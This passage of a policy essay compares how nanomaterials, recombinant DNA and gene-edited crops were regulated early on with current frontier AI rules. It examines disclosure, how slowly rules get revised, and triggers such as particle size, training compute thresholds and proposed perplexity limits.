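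Carbon nanotubes caused more alarm because some look like asbestos fibres. In 2008, researchers put several kinds into body cavities in mice that are lined with tissue similar to the chest lining, where asbestos causes cancer. Long nanotubes caused inflammation much like that from long asbestos fibres, while short ones did not. One type, MWCNT-7, later caused cancer in rodents that inhaled it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" and says there is too little evidence to classify any other carbon nanotube.

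Nanosilver can harm algae and small water animals at very low concentrations, though scientists disagree on whether the particles themselves or the silver ions that dissolve from them cause the harm. Sunscreen studies are more reassuring, since nanoparticles reached the outer layer of skin but very rarely got into the blood or organs.

Human illness is much harder to assess. Rasmussen and colleagues' review of 25 years of research describes no group of workers or consumers known to have fallen ill from a manufactured nanomaterial. This is encouraging, but asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, and Hansen and colleagues listed the lack of studies of exposed people among the critical research gaps. Conditions in some factories were also worse than the industry's high-tech image suggested. In 2006, a *Washington Post* reporter visited a nanomaterials company and found workers in face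 masks covered with pale dust from the buckets of powder they were emptying.

The lack of data has also hurt some manufacturers. Companies want to use carbon nanotubes in batteries for electric cars, and EPA has allowed some new types on condition that factories enclose every process that could release them into the air. MWCNT-7 is the only nanotube with a long-term inhalation study that meets international standards, so EPA used its data to estimate the risk from the new ones. The estimate was between 2 and 6.8 extra cancers per million people, compared with EPA's limit of one. Rasmussen and colleagues think this may be too cautious, because MWCNT-7 is unusually rigid and more potent than any other nanotube tested in this way.

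The effect of missing evidence depended on whether the law treated a nanomaterial as a new or an existing chemical. EPA could impose precautions when it reviewed a new chemical and keep them until someone produced better evidence. But a company could usually keep selling a nanoscale version of an existing chemical until EPA produced evidence of a risk. The voluntary schemes for collecting data from companies changed neither rule.

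### Two judgements of the record

Hansen and colleagues think governments were too slow. More than twenty years after the first studies, they wrote, "many governments still call for more information as a substitute for action". They accepted the need for more research but argued that regulators already knew enough to avoid basic mistakes. For instance, regulators could have sorted materials by how long they last in the body and how likely people are to inhale them, then dealt with the most worrying ones.

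In the United States, the National Nanotechnology Initiative both promoted nanotechnology and coordinated the research into its risks. An agency that wants a technology to succeed may be slow to look for reasons to restrict it. The Environmental Defense Fund complained about this conflict of interest in 2007, and the National Academies later recommended giving the two jobs separate managers and budgets.

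Andrew Maynard, who co-wrote the chapter and helped lead the US government's early work on the risks of nanotechnology, has also given a much more favourable account. In an article for The Conversation, he and his co-author Dudley argue that the field largely got it right. They recall that nanotechnology once seemed as threatening as AI does now. Activists protested, extremists carried out a bombing campaign against researchers, and some people feared that self-copying machines would turn the planet into "gray goo".

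Maynard and Dudley say that officials and scientists responded by consulting widely, including with people who knew little about the technology but understood its possible effects. Congress wrote this commitment into law in 2003. Companies, campaigners and governments formed partnerships and agreed on standards, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development brought together regulators from many countries. In their view, this work allowed nanotechnology to thrive.

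The two accounts partly cover different questions. The chapter is about whether governments reduced people's exposure once there were signs of danger, and the article is about whether the technology developed without losing public trust. A technology can develop without losing public trust even if governments fail to reduce people's exposure.

However, they also disagree about the facts. The chapter says that governments had done very little to involve the public in decisions about risk, whereas the article treats broad involvement as the main reason for success. Nanotechnology may also have avoided a crisis because it had no scandal comparable to BSE, and because most products did not have to carry a label, so shoppers often did not know they were buying nanomaterials. Wide consultation may well have helped, but Maynard and Dudley do not show that it was the main reason.

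### Disclosure as a first step for AI

Many people who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI agree that developers should disclose more. Casper and colleagues want governments to require disclosure. Even the seventeen researchers they were responding to called for more openness about how companies develop AI and better monitoring of harm after release.

Collecting information first makes sense as a starting point because people who think AI might cause a catastrophe and people who think the fears are exaggerated can both benefit from seeing the results of safety tests. If the results are reassuring, a government can drop the reporting requirement without having blocked any products.

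The history of nanomaterials gives little reason to fear that disclosure rules lead to much stricter ones. EPA took more than nine years to go from requesting existing information to requiring it, and even then it did not require new tests. Governments seem at least as likely to keep collecting information when they should be making a decision.

Voluntary disclosure might work better for frontier AI than it did for nanomaterials, because only a few companies build the most capable models and officials already know who they are. But the incentives are similar, since a company that publishes a worrying test result attracts attention that a less open rival avoids. Casper and colleagues mention lawyers advising against putting dangers in writing, which resembles Burdock's advice to nanotechnology companies.

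Maynard and Dudley wanted governments to hear early on from other people whom the technology would affect, rather than rely on the companies alone. A teacher or a nurse, for example, may notice a problem that no laboratory thought to test for. When Maynard and Dudley wrote their article for The Conversation, the White House was consulting mainly the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

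It also matters whether a rule makes companies look for problems or only report the ones they have already found. EPA's nanomaterials rule requires only reporting, so a manufacturer that has never studied its product's toxicity has no toxicity findings to report. An AI disclosure rule written the same way would collect the least information from the developers that tested their models least.

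## Whether early rules can be revised once they prove wrong

People who favour early rules usually assume that a government can relax them later if the danger turns out to be small, while people who prefer to wait often doubt it. Past cases support both views. The NIH substantially relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines after two and a half years, but American and European regulators took more than thirty years to do anything similar for genetically modified crops.

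| Rule | Adopted | First substantial correction | Time since adoption | Time since formal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | December 1978 | 2½ years | 15 months |
| USDA crop rules | 1987 | May 2020, until a court annulled it in December 2024 | 33 years | About 12 years |
| EU GMO law | 1990 | June 2026, applying from July 2028 | 36 years, or 38 until it applies | About 3 years |

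Choosing the dates involves some judgement. The USDA had earlier let developers of many crops notify it instead of applying for a permit, but it kept the plant-pest test that decided which crops the rules covered. The EU replaced its directive in 2001, but mainly to make the rules stricter.

The European figure may also overstate how slowly the EU corrected its rules, because the gene-editing tools that led to the reform did not exist in 1990. If we count from 2018, when a court ruling made the problem obvious, the correction took eight years, or ten if we count until the new law applies. The EU has not relaxed its rules for crops that contain DNA from unrelated species. The law's preamble, in the Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), says there is "no indication" that those rules need changing.

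### The 2018 ruling on gene-edited plants

Plant breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the few plants with useful ones. The 2001 directive exempted this practice, known as mutagenesis. Newer tools such as CRISPR let scientists make a mutation at a chosen place in the DNA, and it was unclear whether the exemption covered these tools too. The question reached the EU's highest court after Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and others brought a case against the French government.

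On 25 July 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the exemption covers only techniques with a record of conventional use and a long record of safety (*Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). Techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 had neither, so plants made with them needed the same consent as any other GMO.

EU Law Analysis (2018) reports that Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, was growing a gene-edited cabbage at the time of the ruling and photographed it before and after. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he said, and he wondered whether he had to remove it. Other scientists called the decision "catastrophic" or "absurd".

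The court had a reasonable basis for its decision, since the directive's preamble tied the exemption to a safety record. But the result was odd, because a breeder could freely sell a plant with many random mutations, while a plant with a single deliberate mutation needed full authorisation, even if the two had the same DNA. The judges could not add a new category to the directive, and the Commission could not update the list of techniques by itself. Only the European Parliament and the national governments could change the law.

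EU governments asked the European Commission for a study in November 2019. The study, published in April 2021, concluded that the GMO rules were not fit for regulating many gene-edited plants. It found that the requirements could be disproportionate and that officials would struggle to enforce them, because laboratory tests cannot always distinguish an edited plant from one that mutated naturally.

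The Commission spent two more years on consultations and an impact assessment before it proposed a reform in July 2023. According to the Council of the EU's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026), Parliament settled its position in April 2024, but the governments took until March 2025 to agree on theirs. The two sides reached a deal at their fourth negotiating session, in December 2025.

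The deal had barely enough support to pass. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques* reports that when ministers voted in April 2026, six countries opposed it and three, including Germany, abstained. Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* puts the support at 18 countries with about 66 per cent of the EU's population, just above the required 65 per cent. Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026.

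### Two categories of edited plant

The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, covers edited plants with no added DNA from species they could not cross with, and divides them into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Plants with DNA from unrelated species |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Limited changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding | All other edited plants | Most GM crops now on the market |
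| Before sale | Officials check that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment adapted to the plant, then authorisation | Full GMO risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | Seed and other planting material only | All products | All products |
| National ban on growing | No | Yes | Yes |

The criteria for category 1 are mostly numerical. A developer may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) at a time and delete any number, but may make no more than three such changes in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. The developer may also insert longer pieces from the plant's own species or one it can cross with, as long as they do not interrupt a gene in a way that breeding would not. The total may not exceed 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, could have up to 120.

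Parliament also insisted that plants designed to tolerate herbicides should not qualify for category 1, however small the edit. The final law excludes both these plants and those that make a known insecticide. The herbicide exclusion is one of the few signs in the law that legislators had learned from the first generation of GM crops, since herbicide-tolerant crops had contributed to America's resistant weeds.

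The procedure should be much faster than the old one. A company that wants to sell an edited wheat applies to EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, which has 30 working days to say whether the plant meets the criteria. The Commission then has another 30 working days to prepare a decision. National representatives advise on that decision but cannot block it, so they could not cause the kind of deadlock that has held up the renewal of MON810 maize since 2017.

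The European Commission notes that edited plants will still fall under the old rules until 17 July 2028. Before then, it must specify what evidence developers have to submit. In its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the Commission plans to adopt these details in early 2028. Parliament and the governments then have two months to object, which they can extend by two more. EFSA intends to finish its guidance only after the Commission adopts the details, which leaves little room for delay.

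### Objections to the new categories

Five of the governments that voted against the regulation explained why in statements collected in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on plants* (2026). Hungary made the best point, calling the law "conceptually flawed" because it sorts plants by the type and number of changes to their DNA rather than by the properties those changes produce. A single deletion could raise the level of a natural toxin, while a hundred other changes might have no effect.

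Supporters can answer that conventional breeding can produce the same deletion without a GMO risk assessment. This is a good argument for treating the two plants alike, but it does not show that either is safe, and it depends on the numerical limits matching what breeders can achieve. Austria said nobody had justified those limits scientifically. It also objected that negotiators had exempted changes outside protein-coding DNA from the limit of three per gene, which went beyond what the governments had agreed among themselves.

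Several governments wanted labels on food from category 1 plants. These labels would be hard to enforce if no laboratory could detect the edit, but shops already sell organic food based on paperwork. Austria also asked how organic farmers could obey the regulation's ban on edited plants if the products they bought, such as animal feed, were unlabelled. The law partly addresses this by not penalising farmers for accidental or unavoidable traces, and by requiring labels on seed so that they will at least know what they are planting.

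Other critics worried about patents. Large companies hold many of them, and small breeders feared losing access to useful plants. In 2024 Parliament voted to ban all patents on edited plants. It dropped the ban during negotiations in exchange for weaker measures, including a public patent database and a voluntary code of conduct. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that some members tried to restore most of the ban just before the final vote but did not get the absolute majority they needed.

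### The American rule that a court annulled

The USDA had long known that its plant-pest test was a poor guide to risk. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the department announced in 2004 that it would revisit its rules, published a proposal in 2008 and adopted a final version in May 2020.

The final version, the SECURE rule, exempted plants if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The developer of any other plant could ask the USDA to review whether the plant was likely to pose a pest risk, and needed no permit if the USDA found that it was not. This was much closer to the White House's original idea of judging the product instead of the technique.

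Several farming and food safety non-profits sued, and on 2 December 2024 the court annulled the rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* explains that, among other errors, the USDA had failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for changes that conventional breeding could produce. The court considered the errors significant, but it was ruling on the department's reasoning and did not need to decide whether the exempted plants were dangerous.

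By then the USDA had exempted at least 99 plants, and the court let those exemptions stand. Developers with new plants had to use the older procedures, which the department brought back in stages. Permits resumed on 8 January 2025, but developers could not petition to have a crop released from the rules until 3 March, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, a notice from APHIS, the USDA agency responsible. Two companies with very similar plants could therefore face different requirements because one had applied a few months earlier.

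The annulment may not have led to stricter control. The American Society of Plant Biologists pointed out in its *Policy Update* that the older rules did not cover gene-edited crops, and argued that the court had misunderstood this. The society represents scientists who use the technique, but the older test does depend on whether a plant contains DNA from a plant pest, and many edited plants do not. In May 2026 the USDA asked for public comments on a new attempt at reform, 22 years after announcing the first.

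### Why some corrections take decades

The obvious explanation for the difference is the number of people who had to agree to a change. The NIH director could change the guidelines himself after publishing a notice and hearing from his advisory committee. Changing the European law required a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and a weighted majority of 27 governments.

This explains less than it seems to, because the USDA, a single department that could amend its own rules, took about 12 years to get from a proposal to a final version, while the EU took three. The large number of European decision-makers probably did more to discourage anyone from proposing a revision than to slow one down. The Commission had spent years losing votes on GM crops and had little reason to propose relaxing the law until the 2018 ruling made the existing position hard to defend.

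England had the same GMO rules as the rest of the EU until Britain left, after which only one parliament had to agree to change them. Parliament passed a law on gene-edited plants and animals in 2023, and ministers issued the detailed regulations for plants in 2025, three years before the EU's reform will apply. English shoppers and farmers had much the same concerns as those on the continent, so having fewer decision-makers probably helped England change its rules sooner.

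People who benefit from a rule can also keep it in place. A company that has already paid for an authorisation may be glad that its rivals must pay too. In Europe, though, the groups with most to lose from relaxing the GMO law were mainly organic producers, who sell food on the promise that it contains no GMOs, and small breeders, who were partly protected from patented seeds as long as the law kept edited plants off the market. Both had reason to defend the law even if they thought edited plants were safe, so legislators had to offer them something in return. Organic producers kept their ban on edited plants, and the breeders got the patent measures.

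Courts can also prevent a correction or reverse it. American judges blocked the release of the ice-minus bacteria and later annulled the SECURE rule, finding each time that the agency had not examined the evidence carefully enough. The same could happen in England, where the High Court has allowed a challenge to the 2025 regulations to proceed, partly on the ground that the minister did not make adequate enquiries before deciding against compulsory labels.

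An agency can reduce this danger by gathering good evidence before it relaxes a rule and by answering its critics in writing, but that takes time. A legislature has more freedom. American courts, for example, do not usually require Congress to show that it considered every study, so its changes are harder to overturn than an agency's. However, the next correction will then need another act of Congress.

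### Laboratories and farms

A different explanation is that the NIH had an easier task because its guidelines applied to experiments inside laboratories. The organisms were not on sale, so farmers did not have to worry about their neighbours' fields and foreign governments had no shipments to refuse. Most of the people deciding whether to loosen the rules were scientists, like those who wanted them loosened.

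The NIH relaxed its laboratory rules four times between 1978 and 1982, but when its director approved the release of ice-minus bacteria on a potato field, the courts stopped him. The same agency and committee were involved in both cases, but the bacteria were going outdoors, where federal law required a more careful environmental assessment and where local people and campaigners took more notice.

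But the setting cannot explain everything. People in Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected strongly to laboratory work in 1976, yet the NIH relaxed its guidelines two years later. American farmers adopted GM crops quickly, so the USDA faced much less public hostility than European governments, but the USDA took longer than the EU to turn a proposal into a rule.

The NIH probably revised its rules quickly both because few outsiders had a reason to resist and because it had a good procedure for deciding on proposals. A government that copies the procedure for a product already on sale should therefore expect slower results than the NIH got.

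### Review clauses, expiry dates and delegated powers

Legislators who know they may be wrong can build a process for correcting a rule into the law. One version of this is called planned adaptation. As McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) defined it in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, the government must commit beforehand to re-examining the rule and must organise the collection of new evidence in time for that review. They searched American health, safety and environmental regulation for examples and found few. One was air pollution, where the law requires the EPA to review its main standards every five years.

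The second condition is easy to forget, but reviewers without new evidence are likely to repeat the old argument. The NIH's reviewers had the K-12 tests to act on.

The EU's new regulation meets both conditions on paper. The Commission must set up a monitoring programme by July 2028. Three to seven years after the first decision on a plant, it must report on how the law is working, and two to three years after that report it must carry out a full evaluation. Since the first decision under the new procedures cannot come before July 2028, the evaluation will probably come between 2033 and 2038. This schedule gives products time to reach the market, but it is a long wait if one of the numerical limits is wrong.

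Expiry dates put more pressure on legislators, because the law ends unless they renew it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argued that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk, since they will have to decide again once they know more. But legislators may fail to renew a law for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Opponents of a safety law only have to prevent a vote to let it expire, and they can do that even when the evidence of danger has grown.

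Much depends on what happens if officials make no decision. A European consent to grow a GM crop can continue for years while officials put off its renewal, as MON810's did. The new regulation goes further and normally makes consent for a category 2 plant permanent after its first renewal. This spares officials a review they have handled badly, but it also removes a chance to insist on better monitoring.

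A third method is to let an agency or the executive change the technical parts of a law. The new regulation lets the Commission amend the numerical limits for category 1 without a full vote by Parliament and the governments. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) grants this power for five years from 16 July 2026 and renews it automatically unless Parliament or the governments object. Either can also cancel the power at any time or veto a particular change.

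This is a clear improvement on the 2001 directive, under which changing the list of exempt techniques required a new law. If the Commission had had a similar power in 2018, it might have dealt with small edits in a year or two. Member states hostile to GM crops might have vetoed the change, but they would have needed a weighted majority, whereas a large enough minority can block a reform under the ordinary procedure.

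Delegated powers therefore work best for corrections that legislators can describe in advance. The 2001 directive could have let officials add new ways of causing mutations to the exempt list, because legislators could have guessed that such methods would appear. It could hardly have set numerical limits for a kind of editing that nobody had invented.

### The danger of making rules too easy to change

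If officials can relax a rule quickly, companies can lobby them to do so. Companies have a strong incentive to take part in every consultation, while the people the rule protects may not know one is happening. If a regulator hears mostly from companies, frequent reviews could gradually weaken a good rule.

The advisers on the NIH guidelines were close to the people they regulated, and nearly every revision loosened the rules. Even so, the evidence suggests that the advisers were mostly following the science. Tests of E. coli K-12 came before the largest relaxations, and the committee refused to make the guidelines voluntary. But the feared accidents never happened, so we do not know how well the committee would have tightened the rules against the wishes of its own field.

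The SECURE rule is more worrying. The USDA spent over a decade on it and still failed to properly address evidence against one of its main exemptions. Whether the cause was industry pressure or poor work, the exemption would have stayed in force without the court's ruling. Judicial review delayed a reform that was probably sensible overall, but it also served the purpose its defenders value, making an agency explain itself before it loosens a rule.

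The EU has tried to build a similar check into the Commission's new power. Before the Commission changes the limits for category 1, it must publish a review of the scientific literature and show that the plants would remain as similar to conventional ones in potential risk as they are in DNA. These requirements should make it difficult to raise the limits merely because seed companies ask.

However, the power is poorly suited to tightening the rules. The Commission may change the limits only if science shows that they no longer match what nature or conventional breeding can produce, so evidence that a category 1 plant was causing harm would not be enough. The Commission also cannot add to the list of traits that keep a plant out of category 1. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) notes that officials can still take emergency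 measures against a category 1 plant that is likely to pose a serious risk. But if another edited trait caused a problem that developed slowly on farms, as herbicide tolerance did in the United States, the Commission would have to propose a new law to exclude that trait from category 1. Parliament and the governments took three years to agree on the last such law.

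## Whether a rule can be aimed correctly before the hazard is understood

Early rules depend on a stand-in for danger that officials can check, such as the technique a scientist used, the size of a particle or the amount of computation used to train a model. A law that simply covered "dangerous microbes" or "dangerous AI models" would leave companies unsure whether they had to comply, because regulators could not yet tell which ones were dangerous. The stand-in triggers the rule, and regulators have to assume that it goes together with the danger.

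The assumption can fail through false inclusion, where a rule covers something harmless, or false exclusion, where it misses something dangerous. The 1976 NIH guidelines made both errors. They sent harmless experiments on *E. coli* K-12 to high-security laboratories but did not apply to researchers who bred drug-resistant bacteria by older methods, because those researchers were not joining DNA. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad legal definition of "frontier model" would burden relatively benign models.

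Wrong assumptions easily get into the trigger and stay there because it looks like a technical detail. Politicians tend to argue about what companies must do and leave the trigger to specialists. Once a number such as 100 nanometres is in a law, people may think scientists found that danger starts there, even if the drafters chose it for convenience. Regulators are also unlikely to hear about hazardous products that the rule wrongly excludes, since a company outside the rule has no duty to report anything.

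### Technique as the trigger

Barley resists powdery mildew, a common fungal disease, if a gene called *Mlo* does not work. German researchers disabled the gene with X-rays in 1942, and breeders have since used mutations in it in many European varieties. A scientist could now make the same mutation with CRISPR and end up with an identical plant. Under the EU's 2001 directive, as the court read it in 2018, farmers could sow the X-ray barley freely, but the CRISPR barley needed the same consent as any other GMO. (The EU's reform should remove most such differences when it applies in July 2028.)

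A rule like this is process-based, because it depends on how someone made the plant. It can also miss a plant with a troublesome trait. Breeders have used chemical mutation to produce rapeseed that tolerates herbicides, and European farmers could buy it without any GMO consent, even though this trait contributed to America's resistant weeds. Conventional breeding can cause direct harm too. In the 1960s American breeders produced the Lenape potato by ordinary crossing, then withdrew it in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

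Defenders of process-based rules reply that use of the technique is a sign that an organism is unfamiliar. Breeders have crossed barley for centuries and mostly know what can go wrong, but in 1974 nobody had a list of the harmful properties that recombinant bacteria might have. A rule based on the technique covered all those properties without anyone having to list them. It was also easy to apply, because scientists know which technique they will use before they start but may not know the organism's properties until they have grown it.

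This argument is good when a technique is new, but it gets weaker as people gain experience with it. The NIH dealt with that by exempting E. coli K-12 once researchers had tested it, but EU officials had no power to exempt a technique in the same way.

Product-based rules depend instead on what the plant is or does. Since the 1990s Canada has reviewed plants with "novel traits" however the breeder produced them, so herbicide-tolerant rapeseed made by chemical mutation goes through the same safety review as a genetically engineered variety. Canada's trigger is more closely related to the danger but harder to apply, because a breeder may have to ask officials whether a trait is novel enough to count.

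A product-based rule also requires regulators to know which properties matter. The US Food and Drug Administration could tell crop developers what to check for because scientists already knew how food harms people. Product-based rules therefore suit new ways of making familiar products. If the product is unfamiliar, regulators may have only the technique to base a rule on, and that rule needs an easy way to exempt whatever proves safe.

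### Size as the trigger

In October 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of "nanomaterial" for use across EU law. A material qualified if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Each particle in a clump counted individually.

Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. A powder might contain 900 solid spheres that are 50 nanometres wide and 100 that are 500 nanometres wide. Each large sphere is ten times as wide as a small one, so it has a thousand times the mass. The small spheres make up 90 per cent of the particles but less than 1 per cent of the mass. The powder is a nanomaterial under the EU definition, but it would not be if the law required half the mass to be nanoscale.

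In a second powder, 49 per cent of the spheres are 90 nanometres wide and the rest are 110. This powder falls just outside the definition, although about a third of its mass is nanoscale. Nobody could tell from these figures which powder is more harmful to inhale.

Counting particles made sense because small ones have more surface for their weight and can reach places in the body that larger ones cannot, and a measurement by mass could miss them if the material also contained a few heavy grains. The 50 per cent threshold was less well justified. The Commission's scientific advisers had suggested 0.15 per cent, but the Commission thought this would cover too many materials. It acknowledged that there was no clear scientific basis for any particular figure, and let regulators set the threshold as low as 1 per cent where they had specific concerns.

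The Commission revised the definition in June 2022. It kept the size range and the 50 per cent threshold, removed the option of a lower threshold, and limited the definition to solid particles. It also let companies rule a material out if its surface area was below six square metres per cubic centimetre, roughly that of solid spheres 1,000 nanometres wide. The changes made the definition easier to apply but kept the assumption that size indicates which materials need attention.

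That assumption is only partly right. Rasmussen and colleagues note that some, but not all, metals and metal oxides are more toxic as nanoparticles than as larger particles. Some nanoparticles can pass from the lungs into the blood, but nothing suggests that the risk stops at 100 nanometres. The drug industry uses a cut-off of 1,000 nanometres, and Dionne uses the same one in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. A size cut-off also doesn't account for the shape and stiffness that made some carbon nanotubes behave like asbestos.

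Some countries therefore also require the material to have properties its larger form lacks. This should reduce false inclusion, but no one can know whether a material qualifies until it has been studied. A company that has done no research might reasonably say that it knows of no new properties.

Measuring the particles was also harder than the definition implied. Rasmussen and colleagues show that the result depends on the instrument and on which dimension the laboratory measures. An irregular particle has a longest width, a shortest width and an average width, so the same powder can be a nanomaterial by one measure and not by another. Clumps cause a similar problem because some definitions ignore them, others treat each clump as one particle, and the EU's requires laboratories to count the particles inside.

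The OECD, which sets international standards for chemical tests, published its guideline on measuring nanoparticle size in 2022, eleven years after the EU definition. For most of that time, two competent laboratories could disagree about whether the law covered a material. American regulators partly avoided the problem by not adopting a formal definition. The Food and Drug Administration considers products up to 1,000 nanometres, which gives it more room to follow the evidence but companies less certainty.

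### Compute as the trigger

The main trigger for frontier AI rules is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden set the threshold at 10²⁶ in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. California used the same figure in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI.

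A developer can estimate the total number of training operations in advance by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take roughly three months on about 30,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

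When governments chose these thresholds, larger training runs had been producing more capable models for several years. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), this helped regulators because companies needed scarce chips and energy that officials could track, and the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European threshold therefore covered models of about that scale, and the American one was meant for the next generation. Neither threshold was based on evidence that a particular danger begins at that scale.

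The link between compute and capability has since weakened. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If software improvements cut the compute needed by two-thirds every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ after two years.

Distillation can save even more. A company trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model learns much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Developers have also found that models solve harder problems if they can reason at length before answering. A training threshold does not count the computation this uses each time someone runs the model.

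A large training run can also produce less improvement than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

The clearest evidence of false exclusion came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He said recent gains owed a lot to better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the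 threshold.

Few people seem to have expected this. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on programmer Simon Willison's blog. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted the opposite problem, that cheaper computing would push more and more developers over the threshold.

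McCandlish recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. He thought this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see their figures. The lower threshold would bring many of the excluded models back under the rules, but if algorithms keep improving, some dangerous models will eventually fall below it too.

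Compute is best defended as a first filter. A regulator can use it to decide which models to examine, then judge the danger by other means. California's law requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year. Under the section reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria.

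But a filter works only if the dangerous models reach the second stage. An examiner can clear a harmless model that exceeds the threshold, but a dangerous one that falls below it may not be examined at all. This suggests setting the threshold fairly low and keeping the first duties light, so that they place little burden on harmless models.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring how much a model learns from its training instead of how much computation the training uses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

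Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a stage called pretraining. If the model's perplexity is four, it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Unlike a compute threshold, loss reflects improvements in efficiency, since a model that learns more from the same computation has a lower loss.

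Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, and that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for limits with safeguards before each step up.

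Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but acknowledges that he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) includes his prediction and points out that losses are hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one company splits the passage into 80 tokens and the other into 100, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, although neither model is better.

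Companies could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same secret text. An outside body would have to choose the text and make sure no company had trained on it.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, thought the proposal had a deeper flaw. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. This is a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, such as solving science problems or writing code. The figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores combine results from many tests, and higher is better.

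| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Anthropic obtained these scores under different test settings, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

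Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity, a measure of how good a model's pretraining is. He compared open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, whose pretraining was equally good. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. If the same is true of the leading companies, which he is not sure about, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

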